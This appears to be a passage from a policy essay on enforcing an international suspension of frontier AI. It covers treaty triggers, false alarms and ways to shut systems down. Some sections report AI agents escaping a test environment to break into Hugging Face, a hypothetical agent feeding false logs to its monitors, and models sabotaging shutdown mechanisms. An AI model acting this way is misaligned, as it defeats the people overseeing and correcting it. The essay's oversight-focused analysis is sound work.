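Russia and China do not recognise this. They argue that the European governments and the United States had lost the right to use the clause by violating the deal themselves, and that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Russia adds that the Council has finished with the subject and removed it from its list of business, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Iran repeated the expiry argument in a letter of 2 December 2026 and objected that the UN Secretary-General was still issuing reports under the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

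Under Resolution 2231, the October expiry would not happen if the sanctions had already returned, so the date matters only if the European notice was invalid. The resolution did not assign any court or other body to decide whether the notice was valid, and each state has therefore decided for itself, much as League members did under the 1921 resolutions.

### What was enforced by late 2026

The snapback clause removed the need for one vote, but many later decisions still required someone's agreement.

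| Part of the sanctions regime | What it needed after September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligations | No further vote | Binding according to the United States, Britain and France; void according to Russia, China and Iran |
| UN sanctions committee | Agreement on a chair | No chair and no work |
| Panel of experts | Approval of its members, then renewal after a year | No members; mandate over |
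| Practical enforcement | Action by each government | The EU, Britain and the United States apply sanctions; Russia and China reject them |

The committee oversees the sanctions, and its panel of experts was supposed to investigate violations. China and Russia rejected eight candidates for the panel in April 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members had voted for it. They could not stop the Council from discussing Iran in March, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

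The September veto did not lift any sanctions on Iran. Britain maintains that the UN sanctions bind every member state (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles (NDTV, *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*, 2026). The EU and Britain reimposed their own sanctions within two days of the snapback, and the EU's went further than the UN's by banning imports of Iranian oil. The snapback changed less in the United States, which had restored its national sanctions in 2018.

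Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, alleged that Russia had sent fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The experts would have checked this kind of claim. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States now wants a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, but Waltz did not explain how it would work. Such a body could publish evidence, but it could not make Russian customs officers inspect shipments.

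One of the restored resolutions also orders Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, a fairly close parallel to an order to suspend AI work. The enrichment order came back into legal force on schedule, at least for states that accept the notice. But UN nuclear inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. Their last estimate was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. By September 2026 there had also been more than six months of war, so it is very hard to tell what the sanctions themselves achieved.

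### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the strongest form of reversed voting. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. The winning country has no reason to reject the ruling, so in practice members cannot vote it down. The same rule applies to authorising retaliation.

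The country that wins a WTO dispute carries out the retaliation itself, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. In 2019 the WTO let the United States impose countermeasures on about $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to Airbus, and the United States imposed tariffs within weeks. This partly avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because the country with the grievance does the punishing. It works much less well for small countries. Antigua and Barbuda won the right in 2007 to retaliate against the United States by $21 million a year over online gambling, and had still not used it more than a decade later.

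Appeals turned out to be the weak point of the WTO's dispute system. A losing country could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Governments appointed them by ordinary consensus, so any country could veto an appointment. The United States, which complained that the body had exceeded its powers, blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal. The last member's term ended the following year.

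The United States disabled reverse consensus without changing the WTO's rules. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the losing party can now block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a WTO panel found that its ban on exporting nickel ore broke trade rules. The EU, China and other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States did not join them.

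### The European Union's deficit rules

EU countries are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output. Originally the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, had to vote for each step towards a penalty. In November 2003 it declined to take the next step against France and Germany, even though the European Commission had recommended it.

In 2011, during the euro crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines on countries that use the euro. If the Commission recommends a fine, it stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A qualified majority normally means 55 per cent of the countries, with 65 per cent of the population. A fine that once needed the support of countries with 65 per cent of the population could therefore stand with the support of little more than 35 per cent.

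The first serious test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend a fine, which could be as much as 0.2 per cent of national output, or about €2 billion for Spain. But it could also recommend cancelling the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the country's request. It recommended cancelling both fines, and the ministers agreed in August. The reversed vote made no difference because it protects only fines that the Commission recommends.

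The EU has not fined any country for an excessive deficit under reversed voting. It did fine Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending, so it was capable of fining a member. But misreporting is easier to establish, and the fine was small enough to do Spain's economy little harm.

### The case for automatic rules

Each of these rules placed the power to start, stop and carry out the penalty differently.

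| Rule | Who starts the process | Who or what can stop it | Who carries out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | The atomic authority, by reporting a violation | No single state | National governments |
| Fox's retaliation pact (never adopted) | A state that illegally uses a bomb | Nobody, on paper | Every other state with bombs |
| Iran snapback | Any participant in the deal | A Council resolution that no permanent member vetoes | Each government |
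| WTO ruling | The country with the complaint | Unanimous rejection, or an appeal to an empty bench | The winning country |
| EU deficit fine | The Commission | A qualified majority of ministers, or the Commission itself | The fined country, by paying |

The main argument for automatic triggering is that it makes enforcement more credible, since a state is less likely to break a rule if it cannot hope for a friendly vote afterwards. The less reliable the vote would have been, the more this helps. In the earlier example of five enforcement steps, each 90 per cent likely to succeed, making the order certain would raise the overall chance of success from 59 to 66 per cent. If an ally of the violator held a veto and left only a 10 per cent chance of an order, making the order certain would raise the overall chance from 7 to 66 per cent. But that ally might also refuse to carry out the order.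 If it hosted copies of the suspended model and were only 10 per cent likely to shut them down, the overall chance would fall back to about 7 per cent.

Automatic rules can also help willing governments act together. The snapback gave the EU and Britain a fixed date and a ready-made list of measures, whereas the League took weeks to negotiate its sanctions against Italy item by item. A government that expects its allies to act on the same day has less reason to wait for them.

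The threat of an automatic penalty may also win concessions before the penalty takes effect. After the European notice, Iran made an Egyptian-brokered agreement with the UN's nuclear inspectors to allow inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The European governments did not consider this enough to halt the process, and Iran abandoned the agreement after the sanctions returned. The threat of sanctions seems to have given Iran a reason to bargain, but only until they took effect.

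### The case against, and some replies

An automatic penalty can take effect when it would do more harm than good. Fining Spain in 2016, when about a fifth of its workforce was unemployed, would have enlarged the deficit the fine was meant to reduce. An exception for unusual circumstances could prevent this, and the EU had one. But the Commission used it at the first serious opportunity, which suggests that a broad exception can restore most of the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

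Reversed votes also make sanctions easier to restore than to lift. The Iran sanctions returned without a vote, but lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. An AI suspension with the same design could last as long as one member with a veto wanted it to, perhaps because that country's developers were behind and needed time to catch up. An expiry date would prevent this, though it would also let a violator wait out the suspension.

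Great powers may refuse to join a system that can act against them without their consent. Johnstone argues that the UN would not have come into existence without the veto, partly because the US Senate would not have ratified the Charter. Russia and China accepted the snapback in 2015, but that clause applied only to Iran, and they could expect it to end after ten years. The Baruch Plan would have applied to the Soviet Union itself, and an AI suspension would have to apply to the United States and China.

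In the WTO, the United States, the EU and later China all accepted rulings against themselves that they could not veto. In return, they gained the power to enforce trade rules against others. A suspension treaty could offer a similar exchange, because each power would gain assurance that its rival had also stopped. But the United States withdrew its cooperation when it came to dislike the WTO's rulings, so a power that accepts automatic enforcement at first may not keep accepting it.

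These cases best support the objection that automatic triggers shift discretion to the decision about whether a violation has occurred. The Commission avoided fines by deciding what to recommend, and Russia and China rejected the Iran sanctions by disputing who was entitled to give notice. One reply is that this shift can still help if the discretion goes to someone with less reason to protect the violator. Under the snapback, Iran had to worry about every remaining participant, not just a majority. But other governments can easily dismiss a finding by one interested government. A measurable trigger would leave less to argue about, but it could cause false alarms.

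Treaty writers could also make later decisions automatic. Judges at the International Court of Justice stay in office until their places are filled, so a deadlock over appointments does not empty the court. If the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had followed the same rule, the United States could not have disabled it by blocking appointments. An AI treaty could likewise keep inspectors and their funding in place unless a large majority voted to remove them. That would prevent a single member from halting inspections by withholding its vote, although a government could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

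## What could trigger a suspension of AI

Events that could trigger an automatic suspension include a training run above a certain size, an alarming result on a capability test, a serious incident, a refused inspection, or an early sign of danger such as AI doing a growing share of AI research. Events that are easier to measure are generally weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

### Training compute

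Most treaty proposals start with the amount of computation used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A limit on abilities would be better, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval.

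Before a run starts, officials can estimate its size from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration. The largest cluster that could stay unmonitored under the draft has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A government that discovered a run above the limit would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only if the coalition's technical body approved. This rule is the closest the draft comes to an automatic trigger, because nobody has to vote or show that the model is dangerous.

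A state could still hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so monitors may have to watch fairly small data centres. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* concedes that it may be impossible to detect a small model being trained on one computer, but argues that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years.

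A fixed limit also weakens with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. The fall may now be faster, since Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods and lets officials lower the limits. An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), had governments review the limit at least once a year, by which time it could already be three times too high.

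Governments could also disagree about where to set the compute limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that some proposals would regulate models from 10²¹ FLOP upwards and others from 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or later training and operation as well.

### Capability tests

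Capability tests measure a model's danger more directly than the amount of compute used to train it. Testers might ask the model to break into a computer network or plan the production of a pathogen. Developers, private firms and government AI safety institutes all run such tests. The tests require a model that is at least partly trained, so their results come later than a warning based on compute.

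Scholefield and colleagues describe testing as an immature science. Small changes in the wording of a task can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If a rival government supplies the model, testers also need proof that the government uses that same model, a problem Scher and Thiergart discuss at length.

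An alarming test result can also be disputed. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove it could help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether novices get further with a model's help. Such a trial would be harder to dismiss but would take longer. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

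### Incidents and refused inspections

A serious incident is probably the most persuasive trigger, but it comes after something has gone wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 suggests what follows an incident when no rule requires a suspension. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reported that President Trump raised the possibility of further controls, but in September the American government settled for a voluntary accord. According to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*, OpenAI paused some of its internal training over safety concerns, but it did so at its own discretion.

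A treaty would have to define how serious an incident must be to trigger a suspension. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, so if any incident could trigger a suspension, the suspension would never end. A very high threshold would also be of little use. In an expert survey that Semafor describes, a "catastrophic" outcome meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have fallen far short of that, but it was the kind of near miss that should trigger a suspension.

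Governments could also argue about who was responsible. The database attributed 211 of the 370 incidents to malicious actors, and Finke notes that it may be unclear whether to blame an AI system or its user, owner or maker. Finke also worries that someone could cause incidents on purpose to keep a suspension in place, and someone could do the same to trigger one.

A refused inspection is much easier to establish. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site after the coalition's Executive Council called for an inspection. If one government raised a concern about another, the other would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A missed deadline could be a good trigger even though it proves only that a state is uncooperative, because a state that keeps inspectors out controls the evidence of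 what it is doing.

The state might reply that the site holds military secrets or that the inspectors are spies. The draft partly answers these objections by letting the inspected country approve the team and by capping inspections at 20 per country each year. A bigger weakness is that the Council acts by consensus and starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. A refusal also would not automatically lead to a penalty, because the Council would first have to agree that it was a violation.

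### Early warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that waiting for a model to show a catastrophic ability may mean acting too late. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs, which could include:

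- rapid growth in the AI research that AI does on its own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests
- sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- working practices that leave people much less able to see what AI systems are doing.

Developers would have to slow or pause specified work if there were signs that AI was approaching a dangerous ability too quickly for safeguards to keep up. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent global limit on the speed of AI development, because the United States and China both want to avoid losing control of AI, even if they agree on little else.

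Deciding when to suspend AI depends largely on judgement. Governments could set numerical thresholds for "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual", but they would also have to predict whether safeguards will keep up, and experts can disagree about that in good faith.

AI's share of AI research is an important sign, but it is hard to measure. AI might write 90 per cent of a company's code while people supply all the important ideas, or write half the code and supply most of the ideas. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats AI's role in improving AI as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a future model might build its own successor with no human involvement.

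Only the companies have the data to tell where they are on this spectrum. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants each company to admit outside evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as an employee and would also report incidents. Wagman supports the idea but points out that evaluators inside American companies would not assure China that no other American laboratory was working in secret, or tell the United States what China was doing.

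### Who decides

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute. National AI safety institutes would test larger models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If the institutes found that a model posed an "unacceptable risk" through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the treaty's members would have to make sure that its development paused.

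If the institutes found a model unacceptable, the pause would follow without a vote, but that finding involves a great deal of judgement. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could require developers to keep risks below a stated number, as American regulators do for nuclear reactors, where the goal is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable method for AI. It is also unclear what would happen after inconclusive tests, because the institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model is acceptable, but the duty to pause arises when they determine that it is not.

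Another difficulty is that an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country. The other institutes would then have to accept its results, and the American institute would in effect judge American models. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, although five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

Scher and colleagues would give more power to one international official, the Director-General of the coalition's technical body. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The technical body could also pause a training run, or a class of runs, if monitoring revealed "worrisome" abilities or behaviour.

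The Director-General and the technical body's staff would judge what counts as a security risk or as worrisome. They would probably be less inclined to protect a violator than its own government. But a change by the Director-General would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval, which either the United States or China could withhold. Under the Iran snapback, by contrast, sanctions returned by default. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a pause of that member's own training run. Because the Council appoints the Director-General by consensus, a deadlock could leave the post empty, much as one disabled the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body.

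The draft also deals mainly with training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if simply running a finished model could cause a catastrophe, governments would also need to control its operation, which would require more intrusive measures.

### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 reviews involves a dangerous model, and a test flags 95 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 reviews, the test would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous models and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 9 per cent of the 1,094 alarms would be real.

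A treaty could require two tests to agree before a suspension is triggered. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly flag only one safe model in 10,000, and about 90 per cent of the models flagged by both would be dangerous. But the two tests would agree on only about 90 of the 100 dangerous models, so twice as many would be missed as with one test.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. In the last two rows of this table, the second test repeats some of the first one's false alarms:

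| Rule for raising an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent tests agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two tests agree; second repeats a tenth of the false alarms | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two tests agree; second repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Two institutes' tests are unlikely to be fully independent. The institutes may use similar questions and methods, rely on the same developer for access, or work together, as the British and American institutes did when they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If one institute accepts the other's result, there is only one test. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous one might behave well in both tests.

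The error rates are also uncertain, because testers can only measure how many dangerous models a test catches by running it on models they already know are dangerous, and there are few of those.

A compute limit can make the tests more useful by excluding models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. If 1 in 50 of the remaining models were dangerous, about 66 per cent of the alarms from a single test would be real. This works only if dangerous models tend to be large.

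### Graduated responses

A 9 per cent chance of danger may be enough to justify a short pause but not a year-long worldwide suspension. In the example, acting on a single alarm is worthwhile if the benefit of stopping a dangerous model is more than about 10.5 times the harm of stopping a safe one. A treaty could therefore require a two-week hold and a second test after one alarm, and a full suspension only if both tests indicated danger. If the tests were independent, 100,000 reviews would lead to 1,094 holds and about 100 full suspensions. However, about 5 of the 95 dangerous models caught by the first test would pass the second and avoid full suspension.

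A mild response may also achieve very little. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying 14 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it applied to every small improvement from January 2027. It also estimates that delaying one large pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These estimates come from a forecasting model and are very uncertain, but a pause does little if the work that drives progress continues elsewhere in the company.

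Lifland would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain abilities. A cap could apply all the time, so nobody would have to declare a danger first. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but accepts that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable.

### What evidence should end a suspension

The obvious condition for ending the suspension of a single model is that the developer fixes the fault and the model passes the test it failed. But the developer should not be able to keep retaking the test until the model passes. If a test catches a dangerous model 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a developer that changed nothing would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The developer's own assurance is weaker evidence than a passed test, though it was enough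 for Malaysia to unblock Grok.

A halt to all frontier training is harder to end because no single fault caused it. Miotti's draft would allow the limit to be lifted on "compelling evidence" that an international agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions, including years of success in solving problems of AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

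Finke looked at eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set out specific achievements that would end it entirely. Finke then rated several possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI:

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects national sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
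| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |

Ending a suspension on a fixed date is simple, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A lack of incidents during the suspension is weak evidence of safety because the more powerful models that might cause them would not exist yet. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition, but judging it raises the problems of testing again. In one trial that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

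Finke recommends that limits last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The members would have to agree to those conditions, or else either extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre so far. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires a year's notice, and a departing country would also have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

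A country that wanted to resume training could wait for the limits in Finke's draft to expire. Under the other draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

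## Immediacy: how quickly an order takes effect

A delay between announcing a suspension and starting it gives the target time to prepare. A government that expects a chip embargo can stockpile chips, look for suppliers outside the coalition, and move its money out of banks that might freeze it. A developer can copy its weights to another country or finish the forbidden work. If a ban on large training runs begins thirty days after the order, any run with four weeks left will finish before the ban starts.

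How much a delay helps the target depends on what the target can do in that time. Suppose a state needs 20,000 more chips for a secret project and its suppliers can deliver 500 a day. If the embargo starts after two weeks, the state gets 7,000 chips and is still 13,000 short. If it starts after 46 days, which is how long the League's trade sanctions took to begin after Italy's invasion, the state gets 23,000, more than the project needs.

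### Sudden and gradual sanctions

Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start instead of tightening them gradually. They argue that mild first steps give the target time to adjust its economy, find other trading partners and rally its public against foreign pressure.

A government can reasonably choose to impose sanctions gradually. If it imposes everything on the first day, it has nothing worse left to threaten, whereas a target may concede to avoid the next step. Coalitions can also agree on mild measures sooner than on harsh ones. In *Why do sanctions need time to work?* (1995), Peter van Bergeijk and Charles van Marrewijk argued that a target adjusts over time, which reduces the damage, but also learns how determined the other side is and may give in once it stops expecting the sanctions to end soon.

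It is hard to tell from data whether faster sanctions work better, because governments do not choose at random how fast to impose them. They tend to act fast and hard when they care a great deal and already agree with one another, and both conditions would help sanctions succeed at any speed. Comparing how long sanctions lasted is not much more informative. Governments usually lift sanctions that have succeeded, so successful ones would look short even if speed made no difference.

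For AI, the right pace probably depends on the aim. Gradual pressure might persuade a hesitant government to join a suspension. But if the aim is to keep a state from completing a training run, every month of mild measures lets more chips through.

### The embargo on Iraq in 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 661, which banned almost all trade with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. The ban covered oil from the start and exempted only medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food.

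Circumstances were unusually favourable for the embargo on Iraq. The Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union, long a major arms supplier to Iraq, supported the embargo. Iraq earned nearly all its foreign currency from oil and sent most of that oil through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which both countries closed. Foreign warships later policed the sea routes. In December, CIA director William Webster told Congress that the embargo had cut off more than 90 per cent of Iraq's imports and 97 per cent of its exports.

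Iraq still did not leave Kuwait. On 29 November the Council authorised force if Iraq stayed beyond 15 January 1991. An American-led coalition began bombing on 17 January, 164 days after the embargo started, and drove the Iraqi army out at the end of February.

The embargo was fast by the standards of sanctions, but Iraq had overrun Kuwait within about two days, so even an embargo that began on the first morning would have come too late to prevent the conquest. To comply, Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would have had to give up Kuwait when he already held it. He could also ration supplies to civilians and provide for the army first, and Webster saw no guarantee that hardship would change his mind.

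The embargo took legal effect immediately, which gave the coalition an early start, but the process was slow. It might have worked with more time. Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in November 1990 that waiting 12 to 18 months would be worthwhile if it avoided a war. But Saddam Hussein went on to withstand more than twelve years of sanctions, although by then they had other aims.

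### Stopping a system when the company obeys

A direct shutdown can be much faster. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the American government suspended two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so.

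Indonesia's block on Grok had stopped only people in Indonesia from using it. The American order stopped Fable and Mythos worldwide, because Anthropic, which ran them, switched them off. Access returned in stages and was fully restored on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method of bypassing its safeguards that had worried the government.

Ninety minutes is quick enough for a company that intends to obey, but it might be too slow to stop a company that doesn't, or an employee or intruder who wants to copy the weights. One terabyte of weights crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, so someone could send out six complete copies before the deadline. A copy is of little use without chips to run it on, but cutting the data centre's outside connection before anyone inside hears about the order may still matter more than shortening the deadline.

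Before an order can take effect, the government must also know which company to send it to. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and, because it controlled its own machines, could stop it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later and disclosed the incident on 21 July. Until OpenAI made the connection, a government with full power to shut down the source would not have known which company to contact.

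### When the company can't or won't stop it

In 2025 Barnett and Scher asked whether an American president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines the narrower question of whether American officials could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

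Cutting the power is the last of six rungs on their ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
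| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the landlord of the data centre | One missed connection can defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
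| 6. Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches computers outside US jurisdiction |

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computing capacity. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't control the adapted model or shut it down.

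If private companies do not act voluntarily in such a case, the realistic option is to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues regard cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. Officials might not know where the hardware is, and in two recent events data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

The example is deliberately a moderate emergency. If civilisation seemed to be at stake, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The analysis also leaves out agents that can move to other computers faster than officials can find them. Shutting off computers is unlikely to work at all against such agents.

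Six rungs are reassuring only if their failures are unrelated. If each of the first five had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, all five would fail about once in 400 cases. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several failures at once. False monitoring data, for example, could defeat detection and leave everyone further up the ladder with no reason to act.

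Escalating one step at a time could also waste hours when time is short. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests matching the response to the incident from the start. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes interventions at several levels, from chips and buildings to software and communication networks. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has the technical ability to carry out the intervention but may have no connection with the developer. The owner can often choose how broadly to act, for instance by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre.

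If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions by different owners. Whoever issues the order must find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to contact. An international suspension would raise these questions in every country with copies of the system. Members could save time by agreeing beforehand on who controls what and by keeping someone on call.

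A system might also interfere with its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments with over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs. The situations were artificial, and the rate of resistance was about 16 per cent in a more realistic set of tests. Perez also notes that a model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. People who control that program can stop it by revoking its credentials or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces.

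### Incidents that nobody stopped

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under rules Perez had set beforehand. After Perez excluded incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained. In roughly 80 per cent of these, nothing stopped the system.

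Some of the 80 per cent of incidents could have been stopped, and Perez looked at what had been missing in those cases. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and other systems that act with little supervision, the technical means of stopping them was mostly missing. A new law could therefore help quickly with the first group, but for the second someone would also have to build those means.

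The finding about what was missing is less reliable than the 80 per cent figure. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models' answers matched about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped a system, but only about 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. The database also provides little direct evidence about frontier systems, because it contains only incidents that became public and few of them involved agents.

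Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI systems. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could start again. These gaps are a serious obstacle to an immediate international suspension. A treaty body's order could bind every member government the same night, but an official with no power over a data centre would have to wait for a court or a legislature.

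### Emergency powers in the United States

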